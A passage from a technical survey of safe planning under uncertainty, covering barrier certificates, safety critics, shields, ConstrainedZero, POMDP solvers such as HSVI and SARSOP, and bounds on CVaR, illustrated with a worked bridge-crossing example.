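The p-Sulu Planner optimises the whole path together with the shares before departure. During the run, a simple feedback rule corrects deviations from the path. The rule cannot choose a different route after an observation, so this kind of plan cannot express "inspect the bridge, then decide".

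### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate replaces the explicit budget with a function of the state. The function $B$ has to meet three conditions:

- $B(x)$ is never negative.
- $B(x)$ is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- In every safe state the controller has an action for which $E[B(x')] \le B(x) + c$, where $x'$ is the next state, and it takes such an action.

The probability of a violation within $T$ steps is then at most $B(x_0) + cT$. The proof tracks the value of $B$ through a run and holds it fixed from the first violation onward. By the third condition, the expected value of this tracked quantity rises by at most $c$ per step, so after $T$ steps it is at most $B(x_0) + cT$. The tracked quantity is at least 1 in runs with a violation and at least 0 in all others, so its expected value is at least the probability of a violation. If $B$ starts at 0.01 and $c$ is 0.0002, the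 risk over 100 steps is at most $0.01 + 0.0002 \times 100 = 0.03$.

The bound grows with the length of the run. The same certificate gives a bound of 0.106 over the 480 dosing decisions in a day. After 4,950 steps, the bound reaches 1 and is uninformative.

When the state is hidden, the certificate can be a function of the belief. The bridge problem has an exact one, the execution risk that remains if the vehicle goes on to act as safely as it can while still heading for the goal. The value is 0.0239 before the inspection, 0 once the bridge is known to be sound, 0.04 once it is known to be unsound, 0.10 on the ramp without an inspection, 0 at the goal and 1 after a failure. With $c = 0$, an action passes if the expected value after it is no higher than the value now:

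| First action | Expected value after the action | Passes at 0.0239? |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 0.10 | No |
| Inspect | $0.02 + 0.098 \times 0.04 = 0.0239$ | Yes |
| Detour | 0.04 | No |
| Wait | 0.0239 | Yes |

Although the controller looks only one step ahead, it rejects the ramp, where the danger comes later. It also accepts the inspection despite the danger at the start. If the inspection finds the bridge unsound, the value becomes 0.04 and the detour passes the check.

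A certificate can be approximate. A designer who overestimates the risk of the detour as 0.05 can raise the starting value to 0.0249, and all three conditions still hold. Underestimating is dangerous, because if the designer assigns 0 to the ramp, the ramp passes the check, and the error appears only once the vehicle is committed and the crossing raises the expected value from 0 to 0.10. Verifying the third condition therefore requires a global computation covering every state the system could reach, including states it has never visited. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) states that finding a suitable certificate for general nonlinear systems with random disturbances is still largely an open problem. Methods that learn one usually have to sample the whole state space densely, which quickly becomes impractical as the number of dimensions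 grows.

The certificate also allows the vehicle to wait for ever. It limits danger but does not require progress.

### Certificates for robots that are unsure of their position

Many robots use a Kalman filter, which represents the belief as a Gaussian with a mean and a covariance. Vahs, Pek and Tumova (2023), in *Belief Control Barrier Functions for Risk-aware Control*, define safety for the whole belief instead of the estimated position. In their simplest example, a drone moves along a line towards a wall at position 2 and may have at most a 10 per cent probability of being beyond it. If the estimate is $\mu$ and its standard deviation is $\sigma$, the safety margin is

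$$h = 2 - \mu - 1.28\,\sigma,$$

which must not be negative. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the estimate can be as high as 1.36. If the sensor fails for a while and $\sigma$ grows to 1, the limit drops to 0.72, so the drone has to back away even though its estimated position has not changed.

The one-step check limits how fast the margin may shrink. The controller must satisfy $dh/dt \ge -h$, so a margin of 0.3 can shrink by at most 0.3 per second, and a margin of 0 cannot shrink at all. Since $h$ includes $\sigma$, growing uncertainty shrinks the margin just as flying towards the wall does. Measurements complicate this because each one changes the estimate suddenly. The method models these changes as random jumps. The check is fast enough for control rates of up to 1,000 times a second. In tests on a small quadrotor with wind and changing sensor quality, it was safer than checks that use only the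 estimated position.

The design limits the risk at each moment, so risks can still add up over the whole flight.

The 2026 paper extends the guarantee to a finite period with conformal prediction, a method that sets a threshold from a sample of past results. Run the system $k$ times, give each run a score, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. If a new run comes from the same distribution, its score is at most the $r$-th lowest with probability at least $1 - \delta$, where

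$$r = \lceil (k+1)(1-\delta) \rceil.$$

With 99 runs and $\delta = 0.05$, this is the 95th score. The method needs at least 19 runs for a 5 per cent limit and at least 999 for a 0.1 per cent limit. If the score describes the worst moment of a run, the guarantee covers the whole run without a union bound over its steps.

The global computation now happens in the calibration runs, so the guarantee depends on how closely those runs match later use. A new environment or a change to the controller can break the match. For example, if an engineer finds the threshold and widens the safety margin accordingly, the robot will follow different paths from those in the calibration runs. Strictly speaking, the engineer then has to calibrate again.

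Vahs and colleagues built the 2026 controller in layers because they think a single tree search handles different time scales badly. Safety requires very frequent decisions, while gathering information and reaching the goal require planning further ahead. Short steps let a search react quickly but limit how far ahead it can plan, and long steps make it react too slowly. In their design, one layer heads for the goal, another reduces uncertainty, and a safety filter corrects the resulting command as little as possible.

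The layer that reduces uncertainty also uses a one-step check to control a long-run quantity. The check uses a function $W$ of the belief that is positive until the robot knows enough, and the controller must choose actions that lower the expected value of $W$. If $W$ falls by at least $\min(W, \eta)$ per step on average, the expected number of steps needed is at most $W_0/\eta$, rounded up, where $W_0$ is the starting value. With $W_0 = 10$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the bound is 20 steps. Waiting at the bridge would fail this check because it never reduces uncertainty. Earlier methods lowered a direct measure of uncertainty at each step and could get stuck when every useful observation was several moves away. Vahs and colleagues instead learn $W$ by reinforcement learning, so that it reflects how much work remains.

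They tested the controller in simulation and on a space-robotics platform, where the robot worked out its position by bumping into the walls. They report better safety and task success than with constrained POMDP solvers. The controller ran in real time with beliefs described by more than 10,000 numbers.

### Checking the long-run probability itself

A more direct approach computes the probability of staying safe over the whole period in advance and then controls how that probability changes. Wang, Jing and colleagues (2024), in *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning*, call this probabilistic invariance. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that the system stays safe over the chosen period if it starts in state $x$. The designer wants $F$ to be at least $1 - \epsilon$ on average. In its simplest form, the condition on each action is

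$$\text{expected rate of change of } F \;\ge\; -\lambda \left[F - (1 - \epsilon)\right],$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 1$ per second, a system with $F = 0.98$ may let $F$ fall by up to 0.03 per second on average. At 0.95 it may not let $F$ fall at all, and at 0.93 it has to raise $F$ by at least 0.02 per second.

To prove this case, let $g(t)$ be the amount by which the average of $F$ at time $t$ exceeds $1 - \epsilon$. If every action satisfies the condition, then $g'(t) \ge -\lambda g(t)$, so $g(t) \ge g(0)\,e^{-\lambda t}$, and $g$ stays positive if it starts positive. For many systems the condition is linear in the control input, and a controller can enforce it by solving a small optimisation problem at each moment. The underlying controller can be of any kind, including a neural network.

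However, the theorem requires the condition to hold at all times, including after a violation. Inside the unsafe region $F$ is 0 and stays 0 for a moment whatever the controller does, while the condition requires it to rise. If the controller can meet the condition only until the first violation, the total risk can exceed $\epsilon$. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent and the system first passes a hazard with a 4 per cent risk. In the runs that survive, $F$ rises to 1. The condition then lets the controller spend that surplus, and $F$ can drift down almost to 0.95 before the next hazard. The total risk approaches

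$$1 - 0.96 \times 0.95 = 0.088.$$

The failed runs should count against the surplus, but the controller in a surviving run adds the surplus to its risk budget. A stricter rule, under which $F$ never falls on average, prevents this. This rule is the barrier certificate with $B = 1 - F$ and $c = 0$, and it keeps the total at 4 per cent. The designer can allow the remaining 1 per cent by keeping a running budget, as in risk allocation.

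Computing $F$ is the global part of this method. Wang and colleagues estimate it from simulated runs or by working backwards through an approximate model. They can reweight runs made with one controller to evaluate another, but the weights become erratic if the two controllers behave very differently over a long run. They assume that the controller knows the state. When it does not, $F$ has to be a function of the belief, which is a much larger function to compute.

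### Safety critics

A safety critic learns this function from experience. Its estimate $\hat\rho(b,a)$ is the execution risk if the controller takes action $a$ at belief $b$ and then follows its usual policy. Training applies the recursion for execution risk one step at a time. The target is 1 after a violation and otherwise the critic's own estimate for the next belief and action.

This recursion passes risk estimates backwards from later steps to earlier ones. In the first round of training at the bridge, the critic can learn that crossing without an inspection has a risk of 0.10. In the next round, it can learn that the ramp leading to that crossing has the same risk. A ten-step ramp takes ten rounds if each round updates every step once, but the trained critic still returns the risk estimate in a single lookup. Unlike a predictor whose labels cover only a fixed number of steps, the critic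 has no built-in risk horizon.

The recursion also lets small errors build up. Suppose that, at every belief, the average target exceeds the critic's estimate for the chosen action by at most $\eta$. The estimate then meets the conditions for a barrier certificate with $c = \eta$, and the true risk over $T$ steps is at most

$$\hat\rho(b_0, a_0) + \eta T.$$

If the critic predicts a risk of 0.03 and $\eta$ is 0.001, the upper limit on the true risk over 100 steps is 0.13. An error of a tenth of a percentage point per step can therefore make the true risk more than four times the prediction. For a useful limit of 0.04, $\eta$ has to be 0.0001.

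A low average error on the training data is not enough to show that a one-step check using the critic's estimates controls long-run risk. A controller that selects actions with low estimated risk tends to choose those whose risk the critic has underestimated, so the critic's errors are worse than average on the chosen actions. The critic's estimates also depend on the continuation policy that produced the data.

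The global computation is done during training, which may take very long when failures are rare. If one run in 10,000 fails, 10,000 runs contain about one failure, which is too little data to learn much about the cause. Engineers usually have to simulate the dangerous situations deliberately and then correct the risk estimate for having made them more common.

### Shields

A shield blocks unsafe actions without estimating a probability. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) uses the support of the belief, which is the set of states with probability above zero. Before training, an algorithm finds every support from which some policy can avoid a violation with certainty. During the run, the shield blocks any action that could lead to a support outside this collection.

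Suppose inspecting the bridge and taking the detour carried no risk. At the start, the support contains both "sound" and "unsound". The shield blocks the ramp because an unsound bridge would lead to a failure, but it permits the inspection and the detour. After a good inspection, only "sound" remains, so the ramp becomes available. The algorithm needs to know which transitions and observations are possible but not how likely they are, so errors in the probabilities do no harm unless the model treats a possible transition or observation as impossible, or an impossible one as possible.

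The shield is so strict that it treats a one-in-a-million chance of an unsound bridge the same as a 90 per cent chance. In the original bridge problem, the inspection and the detour can both fail, so the shield would allow the vehicle only to wait. The number of supports is finite, but it roughly doubles with each additional state. Ten states have 1,023 possible supports, and 30 have more than a billion, although algorithms can often avoid listing them all.

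Carr and colleagues found that shields could speed up deep reinforcement learning as well as keep it safe. Some agents remained safe after the researchers removed the shield, which can help when the shield is too cautious. But removing the shield also removes the certainty, because safety then depends on what the agent has learned rather than on the model.

### Failure estimates inside a search

A planner can also search a few steps ahead and use a long-run estimate for later steps, as in bi-directional value learning, the 2019 method behind Kim and colleagues' rover experiments. Before the run, a backward phase computes long-range costs and risks over a graph of beliefs, which gives the rover a cautious basic policy. A forward phase then simulates possible futures from the current belief and improves that policy locally. However, each map requires its own graph.

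*ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian et al., 2024) replaces the graph with a neural network. It extends AlphaZero, a game-playing program that combines a network with tree search, to handle beliefs and risk limits. The network takes a summary of the belief, such as its mean and standard deviation, and outputs the expected return, a suggested distribution over actions and the probability of failure during the rest of the run. To train the network to predict the failure probability, the method plays complete runs and labels each belief 1 if the run later failed and 0 otherwise.

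During the search, the planner combines the immediate risk $p$ of an action with the estimated later risk $p'$:

$$p + \delta\,(1 - p)\,p',$$

where $\delta$ is a discount on later failures. It averages the results over all simulated futures of the action to get $F(b,a)$, now a probability of failure, and chooses the action with the best combination of estimated return and search effort among those whose $F$ is below a threshold.

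The formula treats present and later failures as independent, so it would double-count a fixed hidden danger, as in the two-span bridge, unless $p'$ came from a belief that excludes the failed states. This makes no difference in two of the three test problems, where a failure can occur only at the end of a run. The average also includes futures that result from exploratory actions in the search, so it can overstate the risk of an inspection. Training data from runs that ignored inspection results can cause the same error.

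The threshold starts at the designer's target $\Delta_0$ and adapts during the search. Each time the planner updates an action's risk, it raises the threshold by $\eta(1 - \Delta_0)$ if that risk exceeds the threshold and lowers it by $\eta\Delta_0$ otherwise, where $\eta$ is now a small step size. It also keeps the threshold between the lowest and highest risks of the actions it has tried, but never applies a threshold below $\Delta_0$. If a vehicle with a target of 0.03 finds the bridge unsound and has tried only the detour and the ramp, the threshold rises to at least 0.04 and the detour becomes admissible. The planner therefore always has an admissible action, but only because it relaxes the limit when necessary.

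Moss and colleagues tested the method on three problems. In their version of LightDark, an agent on a line has to stop near the origin but can observe its position well only when far from it. The second problem is a simplified form of aircraft collision avoidance. In the third, an operator injects carbon dioxide underground and must avoid leaks. The target failure rates were 1, 1 and 5 per cent, respectively. The table gives the share of 100 runs that failed, with the average return in brackets.

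| Version | LightDark | Collision avoidance | Carbon storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1% (13.07) | 0% (−0.74) | 5% (2.62) |
| Fixed threshold | 66% (27.47) | 3% (−1.00) | 69% (6.18) |
| Search without the network | 1% (1.86) | 32% (0.00) | 100% (6.87) |
| Suggested actions only, no search | 1% (12.88) | 0% (−0.86) | 6% (2.45) |
| Failure estimate only, one step ahead | 80% (0.05) | 0% (−1.62) | 0% (0.00) |

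The planner with a fixed threshold followed a stricter rule than the full method but failed far more often. The rule sets an action's score to zero if its estimated risk exceeds the threshold. When every action exceeds it, all the scores are zero, and the planner can no longer distinguish an action slightly over the threshold from one that is certain to fail. This could explain much of the result, although Moss and colleagues did not isolate the cause. They attribute the result more generally to using a fixed limit that ignores the outcomes of the planner's actions.

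Without any search, the network's suggested actions did almost as well as the full method. By the end of training, the network therefore does most of the global computation, and the search adds a modest improvement.

The last row shows that choosing actions by a long-run failure estimate alone can still work poorly. In carbon storage, this avoided every leak but earned nothing, and in LightDark it failed in 80 per cent of runs. A likely reason is that the estimate assumes the full planner will make the later decisions. If that planner can recover from almost any position, all actions look about equally safe, and small errors in the network determine which one is chosen. A controller that keeps following the estimate then never makes the recovery.

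In LightDark, the full method also beat a version that penalised failure, across a wide range of penalties. But 100 runs are too few to confirm a 1 per cent failure target, because one failure in 100 is consistent with a true rate between about 0.03 and 5.4 per cent.

The adaptive rule does not fill this gap. It comes from adaptive conformal inference, which controls how often a sequence of values falls outside its limits in the long run. Here the values are the risk estimates of the actions the search visits, so the rule pushes the share of visits above the threshold towards $\Delta_0$. That share differs from the probability that the vehicle fails, though both have the same target. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that the method may deviate from the intended safety level when its estimates are approximate. In LightDark, a larger step size loosened the threshold faster and produced higher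 returns at greater risk, so the agent's risk depends on the step size as well as the designer's target.

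## Exact and near-exact solutions to test against

Judging how close a controller is to optimal requires a reference solution, either exact or with a proven error bound. Checking the failure target isn't enough, because a controller can meet it with a much higher expected cost than necessary, or miss it because no controller could meet it. Several good methods can produce a reference solution for problems with a few thousand states and an expected-cost objective. With a tail-risk objective or continuous states, it is often possible only to bound the best value, sometimes only from one side.

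### Enumerating beliefs and plans

If the problem is small and has a deadline, a program can list every belief the controller could reach and work backwards, as in the hand solution of the bridge. With four actions and two possible observations, four decisions lead to at most $8^4 = 4{,}096$ final beliefs. The answer is exact but holds only for the given starting belief.

Alpha-vectors cover all starting beliefs at once. An alpha-vector lists the expected cost of one complete plan in each hidden state, and the plan's cost at any belief is the average of these entries. Without waiting, the bridge problem has six plans:

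| Plan | Cost if sound | Cost if unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 0 | 100 |
| Detour | 9 | 9 |
| Inspect, then follow the result | 4 | 12.82 |
| Inspect, then cross regardless | 4 | 102 |
| Inspect, then take the detour regardless | 12.82 | 12.82 |
| Inspect, then do the opposite | 12.82 | 102 |

For each of the last three plans, some other plan is at least as good in both states and better in at least one. No belief can make such a plan the only best choice, so the algorithm deletes it. The remaining three are the terms of the formula for $V(p)$ given earlier. Waiting first adds 0.5 to both entries of a plan, so another round of calculation produces no useful new plans. The three vectors are therefore exact even though the vehicle may wait any number of times.

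The difficulty is the number of candidates. A new plan consists of an action and one existing plan for each observation, so with four actions and two observations, $n$ vectors can produce $4n^2$ new ones. Starting from one vector, four rounds give 4, 64, 16,384 and then more than a billion. Deleting the useless vectors after every round usually keeps the set far smaller, but isn't guaranteed to.

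### Probabilistic model checkers

A probabilistic model checker takes a model and a quantity to compute, such as the highest probability of reaching the goal without a failure, and returns its value or a pair of bounds on it. PRISM and Storm, two widely used model checkers, can do this for POMDPs. They suit execution risk well because they need neither a discount factor nor a penalty for failure. On the bridge, the highest probability of reaching the goal without a failure is 0.976. Minimizing the probability of failure instead would again reward waiting forever.

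PRISM's method, developed by Gethin Norman, David Parker and Xueyi Zou, lays a grid over the possible beliefs, computes values only at the grid points and interpolates between them. The lowest expected cost is a concave function of the belief, so interpolation can only underestimate it. With grid points at 0, 0.5 and 1, the values on the bridge are 0, 8.41 and 9, and the interpolated cost at a belief of 0.1 is 1.68, compared with a true value of 4.88.

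PRISM gets an upper bound by deriving a policy from the grid and evaluating it, since no policy can have a lower cost than the optimum. With this coarse grid, the estimated cost of waiting would be only 2.18, so the policy would wait forever and the upper bound would be infinite. Adding a grid point at 0.1 corrects both bounds, because every belief the vehicle can reach is then on the grid. Storm refines its grid automatically. It can also explore the reachable beliefs directly and assume a simple fixed policy wherever it stops exploring, which gives an achievable value.

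Published benchmarks include models with tens of thousands of states, but difficulty depends less on the total than on how many states could produce the same observation. A belief grid with a spacing of 0.1 has 11 points for two such states, 92,378 for ten and about 20 million for twenty. Undiscounted problems without a deadline are undecidable in general, so the upper and lower bounds on the optimal value may never meet.

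### HSVI and SARSOP

Point-based solvers avoid a regular grid by working only at beliefs that matter for the decision. Trey Smith and Reid Simmons published one of the best known, Heuristic Search Value Iteration (HSVI), in 2004. HSVI keeps an upper and a lower bound on the optimal cost at every belief. The upper bound comes from alpha-vectors, each corresponding to a plan the controller could carry out. The lower bound starts from an optimistic solution such as QMDP.

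Each search starts at the initial belief and follows the action with the smallest lower bound and the observation that contributes most to the remaining gap between the bounds. On the way back, it recomputes both bounds at every belief it visited. Choosing the action this way is useful in either case, because the upper bound falls if the action is as good as it looks and the lower bound rises if it isn't.

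On the bridge, the simplest plans are to take the ramp or the detour, so the upper bound at a belief of 0.1 starts at 9. The lower bound starts at 0.9, the cost if the vehicle could see the state.

| Updates at belief 0.1 | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 9 | 8.1 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 4.88 | 3.48 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 4.88 | 1.98 |
| 7 | 4.4 | 4.88 | 0.48 |
| 8 | 4.88 | 4.88 | 0 |

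The first update finds the inspection plan, and the upper bound drops to its final value. The lower bound takes longer because waiting still looks cheap, and each update adds the cost of only one more wait. After eight updates waiting looks worse than inspecting, and the solver has proved that its plan is optimal. (HSVI's general convergence proof requires discounting. The bridge problem has none, but here the cost of waiting does the same job.)

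Suppose the solver stops after four updates, and a controller under test has an expected cost of 6. The controller's expected cost is then known to be between 1.12 and 3.10 above the optimum. Treating the solver's plan as optimal gives a difference of 1.12, which is correct in this case, but the solver has not yet proved it. The error to report for the reference is therefore the remaining gap of 1.98. This gap applies to the starting belief and may be much wider at beliefs the search rarely visited.

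SARSOP, which Hanna Kurniawati, David Hsu and Wee Sun Lee published in 2008, concentrates on beliefs that a near-optimal policy would reach and deletes alpha-vectors that are useful only at other beliefs. Both solvers can handle thousands of states. In a standard test, a rover moves on a seven-by-seven grid with eight rocks, each of which may or may not be worth sampling. This gives 12,545 states, including the exit.

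### Reference solutions for a risk objective

HSVI and SARSOP minimise expected cost, so their bounds do not apply to a controller that minimises a different objective. For static CVaR, a designer can run them on the enlarged state described earlier, once for each value of $w$. With 100 cost levels, the rover problem grows to about 1.25 million states.

The remaining gap also grows because the CVaR formula divides the expected excess by $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a gap of 0.1 in the expected excess becomes 1 in CVaR. Trying a few values of $w$ gives an achievable CVaR but not a lower bound on the best one, since a better $w$ may lie between them. But the expected excess never rises as $w$ grows, so for any $w$ between $w_1$ and $w_2$ the objective is at least $w_1 + L(w_2)/\alpha$, where $L(w_2)$ is the solver's lower bound on the excess at $w_2$. Closely spaced values of $w$ then close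 most of the gap.

For a chance constraint, RAO\* gives the best deterministic plan if it runs to completion. When the constraint concerns the total reward, cutting long runs short introduces another error. Chatterjee and colleagues stop once discounted rewards can change the total by at most $\varepsilon/2$, for a chosen $\varepsilon$. The policy then meets the risk limit for a reward threshold lower by $\varepsilon$. If a tenth of all runs finish just below the original threshold, the risk at the original threshold could exceed the limit by 0.1.

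### Sampling planners with a guarantee

Sparse sampling also has a proven error bound, and it does not need a finite list of states. For per-step CVaR, Pariente and Indelman's bound, given earlier, is $\Delta\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}\sqrt{K/(2N_b)}$. With $|A|$ actions and confidence $1 - \delta$, its logarithmic factor is

$$K = \ln \frac{2|A|\left((|A|N_b)^n - 1\right)}{\delta\,(|A|N_b - 1)}.$$

With a cost range $\Delta$ of 1, three remaining steps, four actions, 100 samples per action and 95 per cent confidence, the logarithm in the bound is 17.1, so the bound is $6\sqrt{17.1/200} = 1.75$.

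That guarantee allows a larger error than a fixed guess would. The planner computes the present cost exactly from its particles, and the three later costs total between 0 and 3, so guessing a total of 1.5 is off by at most 1.5. The search generates about 64 million beliefs for this guarantee, and it needs about 140 samples per action to match the guess's error bound.

Reducing the bound to 0.1 takes about 53,000 samples per action and a tree of about $10^{16}$ beliefs. A computer processing a billion beliefs per second would need nearly four months. Each further halving of the error takes at least four times as many samples, which makes a three-step tree at least 64 times as large.

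These figures leave out the error from representing each belief with particles. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and no discounting, keeping that error below 0.1 takes about 16 million particles per belief, even if the observations carry no information and the particle weights stay equal.

The actual error is usually much smaller than the bound. If a planner estimates the cost of inspecting the bridge from 100 sampled outcomes, the standard error is about 1.4, while the bound for the same number of samples, scaled to a cost range of 100, is 175. A sampling planner may therefore be a good approximation, but the bound is too loose to show this at ordinary settings. Showing it requires other evidence, such as a comparison with an exact solver on a smaller version of the task.

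A short search can also solve the wrong problem accurately. If the bridge problem ended after four decisions, with no penalty for failing to arrive, the exact optimum would be to wait four times, at a cost of 2. More samples would only make the planner more likely to wait.

### Cheaper bounds on CVaR

Pariente and Indelman's upper bound on a policy's static CVaR from a simplified model, described earlier, has a matching lower one. If the cumulative cost distributions of the two models differ by at most $\varepsilon$, discard the simplified model's worst $\varepsilon$ of outcomes and average the next worst $\alpha$:

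$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{true}) \ge \frac{(\alpha + \varepsilon)\,\text{CVaR}_{\alpha+\varepsilon}(\text{cheap}) - \varepsilon\,\text{CVaR}_\varepsilon(\text{cheap})}{\alpha}.$$

Suppose a simplified model of the bridge gives the correct costs, but the designer knows only that its distributions are within $\varepsilon$ of the true ones. Computing the upper bound also requires the highest possible cost, for which the table uses the cost of each plan's worst outcome.

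| First action | True CVaR, α = 0.1 | Bounds, ε = 0.01 | Bounds, ε = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp | 100 | 90 to 100 | 95 to 100 |
| Inspect | 29.9 | 20.2 to 39.9 | 25.0 to 34.9 |
| Detour | 45 | 35 to 55 | 40 to 50 |

A planner can discard an action when its lower bound is above another action's upper bound. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this eliminates the ramp but not the detour, and at 0.005 only the inspection remains. Pariente and Indelman use the bounds this way to speed up planning. The bounds are limited as a reference because a lower bound for one policy may be higher than the optimum, although an upper bound for one policy is also an upper bound on the optimum.

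The designer also has to find $\varepsilon$. When only the sensor model is simplified, Pariente and Indelman measure the difference between the two sensor models at sampled states before the run, then reweight these measurements during planning. The differences add up over all steps in which the robot receives observations. Their sum is twice as large as necessary. If the true sensor is right 90 per cent of the time and the simplified one 89.5 per cent, they count 0.005 for the correct reading and another 0.005 for the wrong one, although no event's probability can change by more than 0.005 in that step. Over ten such steps their $\varepsilon$ reaches 0.1, which makes the upper bound useless at $\alpha = 0.1$, when 0.05 would be enough.

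Estimating the simplified model's CVaR from $n$ simulated runs adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ to $\varepsilon$. At 95 per cent confidence, about 60,000 runs are needed to keep this term to 0.005, and with fewer than 150 runs the term alone exceeds 0.1.

Pariente and Indelman tighten the upper bound by replacing the highest possible cost with the highest cost among the simulated runs, which is unsafe. In their example, with $\varepsilon = \alpha = 0.1$ and 1,000 runs, by their theorem this bound holds with probability at least 0.89. But suppose every run costs 2 in the simplified model, while 5 per cent of runs cost 200 in the true one. Their formula gives $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and the true CVaR is 101. The highest simulated cost is always 2, so the upper bound is always wrong. A reference solution needs a cost ceiling that also holds in the true model.

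In *Simplified Risk Aware CVaR-based POMDP With Performance Guarantees*, Nutov and Indelman simplify the reward instead. Their method is meant for tasks such as exploration, where the reward depends on how uncertain the belief is and takes a long time to compute. If faster formulas bound the reward from below and above at every belief, the CVaR of the total under each formula bounds the true CVaR for any policy, because the true total lies between the two bounding totals in every run.

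The width of these bounds does not depend on $\alpha$. If the two formulas differ by at most 0.05 at each of ten steps, the CVaR bounds differ by at most 0.5. The bounds hold for every policy, so solving the problem once with each formula also gives lower and upper bounds on the optimum. Nutov and Indelman leave using the bounds in a planner to future work.

They also propose merging similar observations into clusters and treating those in each cluster as equally likely. With five doses and ten readings, merging the readings into two groups reduces the number of successors of each belief from 50 to 10, and the number of final beliefs in a six-step tree from 15.6 billion to one million. Unlike the reward bounds, merging changes the distribution of future beliefs, so it needs an additional error term.

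### Giving the planner extra information

A planner with more information than the real controller can do everything the controller can, so its optimal cost is a lower bound on the controller's. Such bounds, including QMDP, take little compute but can be very loose. If the vehicle could see the state of the bridge from the start, its expected cost would be 0.9 instead of 4.88.

David Brown, James Smith and Peng Sun gave a general way to tighten these bounds in 2010. Their method penalizes the planner for using information the controller would not have. The penalty must average zero for any policy that does not use that information, so that the real controller's expected cost stays the same.

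In the bridge example, suppose taking the ramp without inspecting adds a charge of 10 if the bridge is sound and subtracts 90 if it is unsound. At a belief of 0.1, the average charge is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 90 = 0$. The ramp's total cost is now 10 in either state, so seeing the state no longer makes it attractive. The informed planner now does best by inspecting if the bridge is sound, for a cost of 4, and taking the detour if it is unsound, for a cost of 9. The bound is $0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 9 = 4.5$, much closer to 4.88. A perfect charge would close the gap, but finding it requires the optimal values, so in practice designers base the charge on an approximate solution.

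Extra information also gives a lower bound for static CVaR. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the best plan has a CVaR of 9 when the bridge is visible and 29.9 when it is not. The same holds for per-step CVaR, because the expected CVaR after an observation is never higher than the CVaR before it. It fails for iterated CVaR, which measures the risk of receiving bad news. In the earlier ten-step example, the iterated value was 10 when the controller never learned about the danger and 91 when it did, so the better-informed planner's value is far above the true one and is not a lower bound.

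### When the risk reference is wrong

Researchers used a popular method for optimising static CVaR for years before it turned out to be incorrect. Yinlam Chow, Aviv Tamar, Shie Mannor and Marco Pavone proposed it in 2015, and several later algorithms built on it. The method treats CVaR as a game against an adversary who can make any outcome up to $1/\alpha$ times as likely. Instead of the accumulated cost, the planner tracks a running risk level between 0 and 1, which records how much the adversary has already distorted the probabilities. This is attractive because the risk level is bounded and one computation appears to cover every value of $\alpha$.

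Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, found a counterexample with a single decision. The system starts in state A or B with equal probability, and B always pays 10. In A, the controller can take a safe action that pays 0, or a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and pays 100 otherwise. The goal is to maximise the average reward over the worst half of outcomes. By this measure, the safe action gives 0 and the gamble gives −14, so the optimum is 0, but the dynamic programming decomposition gives 4.

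To see why, let $\zeta$ be the probability the adversary assigns to A. The two actions are then worth

$$\text{safe: } 10 - 10\zeta, \qquad \text{gamble: } \max\{10 - 60\zeta,\; 90\zeta - 50\}.$$

The adversary would choose $\zeta = 1$ against the safe action and $\zeta = 0.4$ against the gamble. A real controller has to commit to its policy first, but the decomposition lets the planner choose its action after the adversary has chosen $\zeta$. If the adversary chooses 1, the planner gambles and gets 40, and if it chooses 0.4, the planner plays safe and gets 6. The adversary does best by choosing 0.6, where both actions are worth 4. Because the actions tie there, the algorithm could return the gamble and report a value of 4 for a policy worth −14.

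The two choices are made in the wrong order, so a finer grid of risk levels does not help. The problem arises in this example even though the state is fully visible, and a planner that applies the same recursion to beliefs has the same problem. Methods that track accumulated reward are not affected. Hau and colleagues confirm that the decomposition is correct for evaluating a fixed policy that does not depend on the risk level. They also found that a published decomposition for a related measure, entropic value at risk, fails even for evaluation.

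Pariente and Indelman's 2026 paper on static CVaR still describes the 2015 method as having formal error guarantees, even though that claim has been corrected. The paper's own bounds concern fixed policies and do not depend on those guarantees.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, traced the error to policies whose actions depend on the running risk level. In a variant of the counterexample with three actions in A, the algorithm's policy takes one action when the level is at most 0.5 and another when it is higher. The recursion keeps the level at 0.5, so the policy takes the first action. The worst half of the runs consists entirely of runs through A, which corresponds to a level of 1. At that level the policy would have taken the other action, so the recursion never evaluates the tail that actually occurs. Godbout and Durand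 prove that the computed value is never below the policy's true CVaR of reward, so any error is optimistic.

Godbout and Durand also show that one policy cannot always be optimal for every risk level. In the same example, the best policies for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach A with a running level of 0.5, but each needs a different action there. They recommend training a separate policy for each target level.

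The optimum computed by the decomposition is still a valid upper bound on the best achievable CVaR of reward, because letting the planner choose last can only improve the result. The lower bound has to be computed from the actual distribution of total reward under the policy the algorithm returns. In the counterexample, the upper bound is 4, and the lower bound is 0 if the algorithm returns the safe action and −14 if it returns the gamble.

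## Measuring the gap to the reference solution

A controller may fall short of the reference because of its approximation, but also because it had a worse model, less information or a different goal. A test has to rule out these other causes, then confirm that the reference itself works, and only then measure the gap.

### Matching the two controllers

Both controllers should use the same model and receive the same observations. A feature such as insulin on board reflects how fast insulin decays, so the reference planner's model needs to include the same decay. Any hard shields or fallback rules should apply to both controllers or to neither.

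The two controllers also need the same objective and risk limit. If one controller fails in 1 per cent of runs at an average cost of 8, and the other in 3 per cent at an average cost of 6, neither is clearly better. Varying each controller's threshold lets us compare their average costs at the same measured risk.

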